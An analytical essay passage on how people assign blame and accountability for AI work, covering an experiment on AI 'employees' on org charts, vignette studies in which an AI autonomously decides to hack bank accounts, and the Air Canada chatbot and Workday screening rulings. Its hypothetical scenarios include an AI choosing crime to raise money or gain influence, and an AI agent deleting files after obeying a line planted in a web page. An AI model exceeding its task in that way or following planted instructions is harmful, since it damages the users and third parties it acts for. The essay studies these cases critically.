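In July 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would give AI workers official employee records and would onboard, train and manage them like human staff, according to Every's *what happens when ai joins the org chart*. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lattice withdrew some of the planned "rights" after a public backlash. Other companies still took up the idea. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) write that leaders who do so hope workers will find the technology less foreign, or that investors and customers will notice the company's ambition.

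At a conference, Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, heard two human resources executives recommend treating AI agents as employees. With Megan Hsu, Julie Bedard and Matthew Kropp of BCG, she then surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31% said their leaders present AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their organization lists AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports that such charts were most common in large companies and in technology and finance. An executive at a logistics company told the researchers that its AI agent has a job description and performance targets "just like anyone else". The researchers' experiment tested whether managers check work differently when they believe an AI employee produced it.

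### Three authors for the same five documents

About a week after the survey, the managers received five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions, finance managers got budgets, and everyone had 20 minutes to review as many as possible. The researchers excluded 44 of the 857 participants for failing an attention check, leaving 813. They randomly assigned each manager to read one of three introductions.

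- In the tool version (261 managers), "you used an AI tool" to draft the documents, and had only recently started using it.
- In the AI employee version (274 managers), the drafts came from "ALEX-3, your AI employee", who had joined the team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's organizational chart.
- In the human employee version (278 managers), they came from Alex, who had also been a direct report for six months and appeared on the chart. Alex was a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere.

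These introductions differ in more than the label. A manager who "used an AI tool" did the drafting with help from software, whereas ALEX-3 drafted alone. Unlike ALEX-3, the tool is also new to the manager, and it would be sensible to check a new tool more closely. The human Alex is a better match for ALEX-3 on both points.

The main measure of checking was F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 1. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of which are errors. She has caught 35% of the errors (her recall), and 70% of her flags are right (her precision). F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the sum of all flags and all errors. Here that is 14 divided by 30, or 0.47. A manager can't get a high score by flagging everything or by flagging only the one error she is sure of.

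Managers also chose whether to ask for another reviewer. Almost everyone did when asking carried no risk, so the researchers changed the rules. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100% of the accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the organization's leadership, the AI system and anyone else.

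### No effect on average, a large one in some firms

Across all 813 managers, calling the AI an employee had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. The accuracy score averaged 0.48 with the tool wording and differed by less than 0.01 with the employee wording. Requests for review rose by 2 percentage points from 46%. Managers assigned themselves 59% of the accountability with the tool wording and between one and two points less with the employee wording, while the AI's share rose by 3 points from 14%. On this evidence, the label alone makes little difference to most managers, although about a quarter of those who read the tool or human wording could not correctly name the documents' author afterwards, which would have weakened any effect.

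The results were different among managers who had said in the survey that their own organization lists AI agents on a chart.

| Measure, in firms that list AI agents | AI tool | Change with AI employee | Change with human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.069 | +0.052 |
| Managers requesting further review, with tickets at stake | 50% | +22 points | −14 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 51% | −9 points | +6 points |
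| Accountability assigned to the AI | 19% | +8 points | no AI in the story |

In these firms, managers who thought they were reading ALEX-3's work caught fewer errors, and more of their flags were wrong. They were also more likely to want someone else to check the work, and they held themselves less accountable.

The size of the drop varies between accounts. Accuracy fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or about 16%, which matches the figure in Wiles's abstract for MIT IDE's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026). But BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes a *Harvard Business Review* article by members of the team, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors. The figures probably differ because the accuracy score also penalizes false alarms, whereas "fewer errors" describes recall, which fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. The remaining gap between 18% and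 19% may come from a revision of the analysis, since Heil (2026), in a post also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gives 17% from a later version of the paper.

More seriously, BCG's summary does not mention the subgroup. Neither does *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026), which says only that people caught 18% fewer errors. Readers of either would think the label made managers in general careless, which the experiment did not find. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a reprinted *New York Times* article, gets this right.

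Rogelberg also reports that participants in the AI employee group worried 7% more about being replaced and had 10% less trust in how their workplace would use AI. In the March draft, the wording that managers read had no detectable effect on their worries about job security. Managers whose leaders already called AI a teammate worried more and trusted less, but this is a survey correlation, and those companies may differ in other ways.

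### About sixty managers per wording

Wiles and colleagues do not report how many managers from firms that list AI agents read each introduction. If such managers made up 23% of the 813, as they did in the survey, about 60 read each one, and fewer have an accuracy score, because 100 of the 813 have none. In groups of 60, a rise from 50% to 72% in requests for review is a difference of about thirteen people.

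An effect that appears in one subgroup but not in another can easily arise by chance, so the effect of the wording has to be compared directly between the two kinds of firm. The evidence that it differed is clear for requests for review (t = 2.9) and weaker for accuracy (t = 2.2). The differences in accountability fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (t = 1.9 for the manager's own share and 1.8 for the AI's). The shift in blame, the result most often retold, therefore has weaker support than the change in behavior.

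Researchers who can divide a sample in many ways will eventually find a division that produces a pattern, and registering the division before seeing the data helps guard against this. Wiles and colleagues registered their outcomes in advance, but Heil notes that the split by organizational chart was not their primary registered one. Wiles and colleagues also tried dividing the managers by daily use of AI, by industry and by company size, and none of these splits reproduced the pattern. They take this as a sign that the chart itself matters. The additional splits do make some rival explanations less likely, but they also show how many divisions were available.

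Even if the subgroup result is real, the reason for it is uncertain. The wording was randomly assigned, so it caused whatever changed within these firms, but whether a firm lists AI agents on its chart was not. Managers at firms that do were more often in the lowest of the three ranks surveyed (43% against 30%) and more often used AI every week (85% against 77%). These or other differences in the managers or their workplaces could have made them responsive to the label. Wiles and colleagues favor the explanation that a label works only where people find it credible. A manager who has never seen an AI agent on a chart may treat the label for ALEX-3 as a figure of speech, while one who works alongside an "AI employee" already has habits for dealing with it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a company removed its AI agents from the chart.

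### Neither a spreadsheet nor a subordinate

Wiles bases her explanation for the change on the difference between using something and delegating to someone. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she compares an AI tool to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in their spreadsheet think they made it, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may at some point believe Steve made it. A manager expects to answer for a tool's output and reads it closely because it feels like their own work, whereas an employee's output feels like someone else's.

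That can't be the whole explanation, because managers also delegate to people, and most of them check the work they get back. In the firms that list AI agents, managers who thought a human had written the drafts scored slightly higher than those in the tool version and asked for less outside review. These estimates are rough, but they go in the opposite direction from those for ALEX-3. If managers had treated ALEX-3 as just another subordinate, the two employee versions should have had similar results. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat AI employees as "a novel category that weakens traditional accountability structures", distinct from both tools and human workers.

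Their formal comparison with the human employee uses the original statistical model with a different baseline, and assumes that the human wording had the same effect in both kinds of firm. The key estimates are therefore identical to the earlier ones and do not independently confirm them.

The proposed difference between ALEX-3 and Alex is that a company can train, reward, discipline or dismiss Alex. A manager told the researchers that nobody would give an AI a bad performance review or withhold its bonus, and added, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that at another company, where the agent is called Kevin, people ask why Kevin made a mistake when something goes wrong. Wiles and colleagues call the result an accountability wedge, a gap between whoever people hold responsible and whoever can face consequences. Such a gap arises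 when a manager assigns 27% of the accountability to ALEX-3, which cannot lose a bonus or a job.

In Gentner's terms, this is a candidate inference that fails. In the employee comparison, the worker answers to somebody for mistakes, and people carry this relation over to the AI agent even though nothing about the agent corresponds to it. They also seem to drop a useful relation, that a supervisor answers for the people she supervises. Wiles told the *Times* that managers of humans tend to think "if someone on my team makes a mistake, that's on me".

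She also suggested that managers see an AI employee's errors as a problem for the technical team, or for the executives who wanted AI employees. The accountability figures give little support to the part about executives. In firms that list AI agents, leadership's share was 8% in the tool version and about 3 points lower in the AI employee version. The technical team was not among the named options. As in Joo's third study, the shares had to add up to 100%, and most of the AI's gain came from the manager's share.

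### Passing the work on

According to Heil, the later version of the paper describes the rise in requests for review as a "hot potato" effect, in which managers pass the document on before anyone can hold them responsible for it. Asking for a second reviewer leaves a record that the manager did not sign off alone. Kropp told Rogelberg that this amounts to "passing the buck" and creates work for someone else.

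But a manager who has checked badly should ask for help. Under the experiment's rules, asking benefited anyone who had caught fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager caught about 40%. In the firms that list AI agents, Wiles and colleagues found that managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often with the AI employee wording than with the tool wording. By that standard, managers reviewing ALEX-3 made better decisions about when to ask for help, even though they needed it more. The researchers did not observe any second review, so nobody knows whether it would have caught the errors the first one missed.

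The results by company size also raise doubts about the proposed mechanism. In companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, managers assigned about 6 points more of the accountability to the AI and about 6 points less to themselves when it was presented as ALEX-3. Yet they checked as accurately as in the tool version and asked for review about as often. This subgroup result needs the same caution as the main one, but it suggests that people can blame an AI employee more without checking its work less, so the change in blame may not cause the change in care.

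### Care before the harm

Wiles's managers still had documents to check after reading the description, unlike the people who judged the ghost pictures or the dangerous cold cure. The comparison could therefore affect how many errors remained in the budget as well as whom the managers blamed for them.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee can make the person who checks its work expect less of herself, even as other people expect more of her. Suppose the bakery's bookkeeper has to approve the agent's changes before they take effect, and her firm lists the agent as a junior clerk. One of those changes would delete the accounts folder. If the label leads her to skim, the invoices are more likely to be lost, and she will also be more willing to say that the clerk deleted them. In the path model of Malle and colleagues, whether she is to blame for an unintended loss depends on whether she should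 and could have prevented it. The label changes neither, because approving the changes is still her job and she can read them as easily as before. An outsider who takes the employee comparison seriously would hold her responsible as the clerk's supervisor.

Managers had no reason to check ALEX-3's drafts less carefully, even though they had not written them and might reasonably take a little less responsibility for the drafting. The documents, errors and time limit were the same in every version, and managers who read that a human subordinate had written the drafts did not check less.

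Wiles advises companies to give every AI agent a human owner who answers for what it does. Kropp does not object to naming AI systems or listing them on charts, provided that companies manage the change in behavior that follows. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes charts that also track access to systems and authority to spend. The experiment did not test any of these measures, but its design suggests that naming an owner may not be enough. The introduction to ALEX-3 already told managers that it was their direct report, yet managers in the firms where such an arrangement was most familiar checked its work less carefully.

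## Who is blamed when an AI hacks bank accounts: experiments on chains of causes

An accident with an AI agent usually follows several decisions. A company releases the software, a user gives it a task, and the AI picks a way to do it. In the experiments on ghost pictures and budgets, the researchers mostly varied what they called the AI. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies that varied who makes which decision, all based on one story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. The results are easier to interpret next to older research in which everyone involved was human.

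### When both parties are human

English judges often say that they decide questions of legal causation by common sense. In 1942 Lord Wright wrote that judges should see causation as "the man in the street" would. Many legal scholars dismiss such remarks as a cover for the judges' real reasons. Summers (2018), in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, replies that psychologists can find out what people outside the law think, and that their experiments support Hart and Honoré's principle about free, deliberate and informed acts. The experiments also support Hart and Honoré's second principle, that people single out whatever was abnormal as the cause. For example, people attribute a fire to a short circuit and ignore the oxygen in the air.

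In Lagnado and Channon (2008), *Judgments of cause and blame*, people rated intentional acts as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional acts or physical events. According to both that study and Fincham and Shultz (1981), people hold someone less responsible for harm that person did not foresee. Hilton and colleagues (2010) found that people prefer to explain an outcome by a voluntary act rather than a natural cause. People also tend to see the later of two events, the one nearer the harm, as more of a cause.

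In many of these studies, the second person acted independently of the first, or unknowingly. Someone who instructs an AI is more like someone who hires an attacker. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events* (Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado, 2024) examines that situation. Ninety people in Britain read about Adam, who contacts Ben online, meets him and tells him how to attack a woman, Veronica. Ben attacks her and she dies. At the trial, Ben says he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says the killing was Ben's doing. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated Ben 91 for blame and Adam 83. The gap in causal responsibility was wider, at 90 for Ben and 75 for Adam.

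The gap in blame is small. A second study with 99 people did not reproduce it, but Cheung and colleagues found it again when they pooled the data. In the second study, some participants read that Veronica survived with a damaged leg, which later caused a fatal fall. They judged both men less causally responsible than the other participants did, but not significantly less blameworthy. In a third study, participants judged Adam less harshly if he had not intended her death, whatever Ben had intended.

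### An AI that takes orders and an AI that chooses

In Carro and Lagnado's first study, 50 people recruited online read that a widely used AI had broken into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. A user named Henry Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly", without mentioning a bank or a crime, and the AI had decided that hacking was the best way to do it. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and Henry's at 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause (80 against 42) and as better able to foresee the losses (68 against 38).

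This result could have several explanations, because the AI acted last and was the only one to break the law or choose to hack. The second study separated some of these explanations by comparing three versions of the story, each read by 52 to 56 people. In one, Henry told the AI to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In another, he asked only for money, as before. In the third, he made no request but told the AI that he had political projects and wanted to fund a campaign, and the AI decided for itself that money would increase its influence.

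When Henry ordered the hacking, the pattern reversed, and people blamed him (87) more than the AI (47). The AI still did the hacking, so this result counts against the idea that people simply blame whoever acts last. In the case of the hired attacker, by contrast, people blamed the man who carried out the order slightly more than the man who gave it.

The rise in Henry's blame is unsurprising, because ordering a crime is worse than asking for money and participants in this version also read that he was "a malicious user". The change in the AI's blame is more informative, because the AI hacked the same bank in both versions. The AI's blame was 74 when it had chosen to hack the bank and 47 when it was following orders. Similar drops appeared in the fourth and fifth studies, each with new participants, which makes this the best-supported finding in the paper.

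Blame barely changed when the AI also set the goal. The AI received an average rating of 73 and Henry 49, compared with 74 and 50 when Henry had asked for money. People apparently care about who decided to commit the crime, and further independence on the AI's part makes little difference. But 49 is surprisingly high for a man who only talked about his plans. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points, so the average may combine people who thought Henry innocent with others who distrusted him or chose the middle of the scale because they were unsure. His rating of 50 when he asked for money may therefore have little to do with his request.

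Participants also learned from the story who had made the decision, because they read that the AI "took the initiative" and had "decided, autonomously" to hack. Investigators of a real break-in would have logs of commands and would still have to determine whether "decided" was the right word. The study shows how people assign blame once they accept that description.

### The same crime with the roles reversed

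For the third study, Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the accounts. With the earlier results, this gives three pairings in which one party orders a crime and the other carries it out. The first row is the hired attack, a different crime judged by different people, so only large differences between it and the other rows mean much.

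| Who orders the crime | Who carries it out | Blame for giving the order | Blame for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 83 | 91 |
| Human | AI | 87 | 47 |
| AI | Human | 57 | 87 |

A human received at least 83 in either role, and an AI received at most 57. When the AI asked Henry only to make money and Henry decided to hack, Henry received 94 and the AI received 26. In the original version, the AI that decided to hack received 74.

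Following an order also reduced blame far more for the AI, by 27 points, than for Henry, whose blame fell by only 7, from 94 to 87. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human can refuse an order, so a human who obeys must share the intention behind it, whereas an AI seems to have little choice. That last assumption is questionable for current AI systems, since vendors train them to refuse such requests. If an AI agent obeys an order to rob a bank, the order does not fully explain what happened, and the failure of the vendor's safeguards also needs explaining.

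Two problems make the gap between Henry's 94 and the AI's 74 hard to interpret. The ratings come from separate studies, so participants were not randomly assigned to a story, and the groups differed in average age (38 in the second study and 45 in the third). The stories also differed in who else participants could blame. When the AI hacked the bank, they could blame a human who had set it to work, but when Henry did, the only other candidate was a machine. A version with two humans would help separate these explanations, but Carro and Lagnado did not include one.

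*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) varied only who acted and found a gap in the same direction. In the study, 513 people read about Jarvis, who uses a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could "take his own decisions". When people in the area fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not it had known about the pollution. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, so not being an individual human did not by itself reduce blame.

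Participants also blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody was hurt, although the difference was clear only when the robot had known of the risk. Stuart and Kneer propose, as one explanation, that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. If so, people might have blamed the AI in the bank story more if nobody had lost money.

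In cases other than the bank story, people sometimes blame machines more than humans for the same conduct. Stuart and Kneer also review studies in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and others in which people blamed robots more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. Whether the human or the machine receives more blame depends on the kind of harm and on whether the AI acted or failed to act.

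### When nobody knows who decided

In the bank story, participants always knew who had decided to hack. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which an investigation traced an error to a bank's lending team, but participants weren't told which member had made it. The team was either two people or a person and an AI. Participants used sliders with one member at each end to show who was responsible. In the second study, with 602 people, the error was either falsified financial information or wrong file numbers. For both errors, the human's score was about 65 when the other member was an AI. When the other member was also human, the score was 51 for the falsified information and 54 for the wrong numbers.

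People also took more responsibility themselves when they imagined working with an AI than with a human colleague. In the first study, the averages were 48 and 41. Even 48 is slightly below the middle of the slider, so people didn't take most of the responsibility, but the difference goes against the common worry that they will use an AI as an excuse.

Nyilasy and colleagues favor the explanation that people see the AI as having less autonomy within the team. In their second study, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. However, participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have called the AI less autonomous to justify an answer they had already given. Moving a slider towards one member also meant moving it away from the other, so participants could not rate the two independently.

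These results fit the bank story if people assume that the human made the decision unless they learn otherwise. People give the human the larger share of the blame when the facts are unclear, but put most of it on the AI when they read that the AI chose to commit the crime. A user who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to show whoever is judging evidence of the AI's choices, and cannot rely on confusion about who did what.

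The experiment by Wiles and colleagues may be an exception. Managers in firms that list AI agents on an organizational chart took less accountability for work by ALEX-3 than for work by a human subordinate. But these managers had read who drafted the documents. They could also assign a share to the AI by name, whereas they had to assign a human drafter's share to the team.

### Adding a developer or splitting the AI in two

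Carro and Lagnado's fourth study added the developer, which is the vendor because it built the AI. The fifth described the AI as a language model that interpreted Henry's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" that carried them out. Each study had about 80 people per version. The paper's main text mistakenly repeats the fifth study's results under the fourth, but the appendix has the correct figures. The table gives average blame in the versions where Henry asked only for money and the AI chose to hack.

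| Study | What the story added | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 45 | 78 | not included |
| 2 | The user's political campaign | 50 | 74 | not included |
| 4 | A careless developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| 5 | An AI in two parts | 28 | 70 (language model), 79 (agentic tool) | not included |

In the fourth study, participants blamed the developer, which had not tested the AI's security properly, more than the AI that robbed the bank. In three earlier experiments, described in *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, people held those who caused a harm more responsible than those who only made it possible. The developer had only made the hacking possible, but participants may have blamed it most because it was a company run by humans and the hacker was a machine.

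When Henry ordered the hacking, participants rated his blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In that version, the developer had found in its own tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to stay ahead of competitors. Participants thought this developer was better able to foresee the harm than the one that had skipped the tests (81 against 62), but they did not blame it more. They may have thought that skipping the tests was as bad as ignoring the results.

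Carro and Lagnado compared these ratings with those from the second study and concluded that the developer's presence reduced the user's blame but did not affect the AI's. This pattern appeared only in the version where the AI chose to hack. In that version, blame for Henry, the user, was 50 without the developer and 36 with the developer (p = .044), while the AI's drop from 74 to 68 was not significant. A direct test found no significant difference between the two drops. When Henry ordered the hacking, his blame did not change.

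The comparison is also flawed because the two stories differ in more than the developer. Everyone in the second study read about Henry's political campaign, which the fourth study left out. Participants in the fourth study also read that he had left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping, which should have increased his blame. The first study is a better baseline because its story has no campaign either. Compared with that study, Henry's blame fell from 45 to 36 and the AI's from 78 to 68. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the p-value is about .17 for Henry's fall and about .04 for the AI's, which reverses the paper's conclusion. This comparison isn't randomized either, so it remains unclear whose blame falls when a careless developer is added to the story.

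Total blame clearly rose, from about 123 points for Henry and the AI in the second study to 187 for the three parties in the fourth. In the experiments in *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, total blame similarly rose when more people were involved. A user who points to the vendor's carelessness may therefore greatly increase the vendor's blame while only slightly reducing his own, though his share would still fall under comparative fault.

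Carro and Lagnado see the developer's high ratings as evidence against a "responsibility gap", the fear that no human will have to answer for what an independent AI does. But the developer behaved badly in both versions. A gap is more likely when a developer tested its product properly but still missed the flaw, and none of the five studies included such a developer.

The fifth study gives stronger evidence that changing the story can reduce the user's blame. When the AI chose to hack and the story described its two parts, participants rated the blame of Henry, the user, at 28, compared with 50 in the second study. The first study provides a better baseline of 45, and the drop from that is still unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ .008). When Henry ordered the hacking, describing the AI's two parts did not reduce his blame, which was 93.

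Describing the AI as two parts barely changed how much blame it received. The parts received 70 and 79, an average of about 75, compared with 74 for the undivided AI. The split also made the AI seem less of a cause, with its rating falling from 80 to an average of about 74 for the two parts. The paper reports a fall roughly twice as large, to 69, but 69 is the rating of the language model alone.

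In the two-part story, Henry made the same short request and the system produced the same result. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants spread responsibility over more parties, even though they rated each one separately and did not have to divide a total. The extra part also puts another step between Henry and the bank, and the hired-attack studies suggest that people see those further from a harm as less of a cause. Neither is a good reason to excuse him. Most AI agents combine a language model with software that acts on its output. An expert witness could accurately tell a jury this, and the jury might then blame the user less simply because the explanation mentions more components.

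### Where people agree with the law

When Henry, the user, ordered the crime, participants blamed him heavily and the AI much less, which resembles the criminal-law rule about innocent agents. The AI's blame rating of 47 still seems high for a mere tool. In experiments by Longin and colleagues, participants judged drivers' AI assistants in a similarly mixed way. Carro and Lagnado did not test a version in which Henry ran ordinary hacking software himself, so it is unknown how much of the AI's rating was due to its being an AI.

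When the AI picks the means, people judge it much like someone whose deliberate act comes between the first person and the harm. The abnormality of its behavior alone is unlikely to explain this. Stealing from a bank is an extraordinary response to a request for money, but a freak storm is abnormal too, and people would hardly give a storm 74 out of 100 for blame or say that it could foresee the damage. Participants' own explanations in the first study most often mentioned intention or foresight (26%) and autonomy (20%), which also suggests that they saw the AI as someone making a choice.

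The law differs from participants' judgments here, because jurors who followed these ratings would put most of the blame on the AI, the one party the bank could not sue. CLIC's *legal causation*, a guide to Hong Kong law, notes that a foreseeable intervening act does not break the chain of causation, so a court would also ask whether Henry should have foreseen what the AI did. In the second study, participants gave Henry 42 for foreseeability when he asked only for money, so they were divided or unsure. A court might also find this hard to decide, and the answer could change as people hear about more incidents.

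People's judgments match the law most closely on the developer. Stansbie, the decorator who left the door unlocked, was liable because he should have guarded against thieves. Participants likewise blamed a developer that failed to test its product, even though the AI had decided to hack.

Participants also did not excuse Henry when they thought the harm might have happened without him. When he had ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored its own tests, they rated the chance of the losses occurring without him at 59 out of 100, compared with 24 when the story had no developer. Yet they blamed him almost equally in both stories. They may have rated the chance higher because they imagined another user giving the same order. A court applying the but-for test would ask whether this particular break-in would have happened without Henry's order, and it would not have. Participants' blame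 judgments were therefore legally sensible here, even though they answered a different causal question.

None of the five stories includes a stranger who slips an order to the AI, as the content author does in the bakery's case. The closest is the version in which Henry orders the hacking, with the content author in Henry's place. If the same pattern holds for the bakery, people who know about the line planted in the web page will mainly blame the content author. Those who know only that the bookkeeper asked for a tidy set of accounts and that the AI agent then emptied the folder are more likely to think the agent decided to do it, and would blame it far more until someone showed them the web page.

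## Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software: two rulings on acting for someone else

Unlike the people in an experiment who blamed an AI for robbing a bank, a company that puts an AI in front of its customers gains if others see the software as an actor in its own right, because the company may then owe less when the software gets something wrong. Air Canada made an argument of this kind to a Canadian tribunal and lost in February 2024. Five months later, a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted for the employers who used its screening tools. Both cases depend on what follows when one party acts for another, the same relationship people have in mind when they compare an AI to an employee or a go-between.

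### A wrong answer about bereavement fares

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot on the site wrongly said that travelers could get the reduced bereavement rate after their trip if they sent in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to another page of the site, according to which the airline did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

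Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The law firm AHBL describes it in *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* as Canada's first online tribunal, which handles certain claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from the documents.

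According to Rivers (2024), Air Canada argued in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. In his paraphrase, the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The airline's own wording also covered human staff, because a "servant" in legal English is an employee. Taken literally, the argument would have freed Air Canada from liability for whatever its employees told customers.

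An employer is generally vicariously liable for what its employees carelessly tell customers, so comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have protected Air Canada. Its defence required the chatbot to be separate from the company and to have legal duties of its own, which a chatbot does not have.

Rivers used a more ordinary comparison, to a static web page. He wrote that a chatbot is interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline is responsible for all the information there, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. In Gentner's terms, he kept the relation between a company and what it publishes and dropped an attribute, the chatbot's ability to hold a conversation.

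This comparison established whose statement it was, but Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Most of these were easy to prove, since the airline owed a customer reasonable care, the statement was misleading, and Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute had he known he would have to pay the full fare. Rivers also thought it was reasonable to trust the chatbot, because Air Canada could not explain why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

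The finding of carelessness has less support. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and Rivers's reasons mostly concern whether Moffatt should have trusted it. The comparison to a website probably made carelessness easier to infer, because when a static page is wrong, someone at the company wrote the error or failed to catch it. A language model can produce a false sentence that nobody wrote, even after competent testing. If an airline presented its test records, a tribunal would have to decide how much testing is enough, and Rivers's decision offers little guidance on that.

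Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages are $10 too low because Rivers used $1,630.36 as the sum of the two ticket prices instead of $1,640.36. He also rejected a defense based on the airline's contract terms, because Air Canada had described the terms without supplying them. A company with a clear disclaimer could still try that defense.

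Air Canada's attempt to separate itself from its chatbot shifted no blame onto the chatbot, and it shouldn't have. By its own account, Air Canada was the party that could correct the chatbot. In the path model of Malle and colleagues, the airline had the duty and the capacity to prevent the error.

### More than a hundred rejections and one defendant

In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the allegations of Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's platform and was rejected every time. One job was similar to the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected 55 minutes later. His résumé listed a historically Black college and his graduation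 year, 1995, from which software could infer his race and age. He also alleged that Workday had trained its tools on biased data, and that some employers used personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse.

In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. The three federal laws he relied on, which forbid workplace discrimination based on race, age and disability, apply to employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that it was neither. But all three define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' legal agent.

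Lin started with the function the employers had handed over. Appeals courts elsewhere had held that a third party can be liable as an employer if an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as hiring or firing. In one of those cases, *Spirt*, an outside company ran a retirement plan using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The appeals court considered what the employer had delegated and ignored how the administrator did the calculations. Lin saw no reason why the administrator should escape liability if it had instead sold the employer a program that did the same calculations. She wrote that choosing whom to reject is no less significant when AI does it than when a person in an office reads résumés.

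She then explained that a software vendor is not an employer's legal agent if its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's vendor is not an agent, and neither is the email provider whose service delivers the rejections. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and the rejection in the middle of the night made it plausible that no person had been involved.

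The spreadsheet contrast depends on who supplies the reason for a rejection and has little to do with the software's sophistication. The employer in the example decided that age mattered, and the program carried out the decision. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on the case, calls the relevant quantity "decisional weight" and treats it as a matter of degree. On this view, a vendor is a legal agent if recruiters almost never overrule its recommendations, even if they formally have the last word. A vendor that supplies a candidate database without scores is not an agent. The same product could therefore make its vendor an agent or not, depending on how an employer uses it. An employer that tells the software to reject everyone without a nursing license is using it much like the spreadsheet, while one that lets the software rank nurses by patterns it has learned has delegated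 part of the choice.

### The legal agent is the company

Accounts of the case often call the software the agent, although Lin gave that role to Workday. One article is titled *AI As An Employment Agent*, even though it quotes her conclusion that "Workday is an agent of its client-employers". Chang's essay argues that the vendor is the legal agent but ends with the words "The algorithm was always the agent". Lin may have encouraged the mistake by writing that the statutes do not distinguish between delegating to "an automated agent" and delegating to a live human one.

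In *Spirt*, the precedent Lin relied on, the administrator was the legal agent and used the mortality tables in its work. Workday corresponds to the administrator, and its software to the tables. A legal agent also has to agree to act for the principal, which Workday did by contract. Lin did not have to decide whether an AI system could itself be a legal agent or an employee.

The mistake affects who pays. If the software were the employers' legal agent and Workday only its maker, Mobley, who cannot sue software, would need another legal theory to hold Workday liable. That would weaken the applicants' case, even though calling the software an agent sounds like a stronger accusation against AI.

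### Whether the court stretched the word "agent"

Workday objected that the words "any agent" make employers liable for what their legal agents do, but don't make the agents liable. It relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Lin's, refused to hold individual supervisors liable for discrimination. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, at the hearing, but she answered it anyway. She reasoned that the statutes forbid "employers" to discriminate and define the word to include their legal agents, so on a plain reading the ban covers both.

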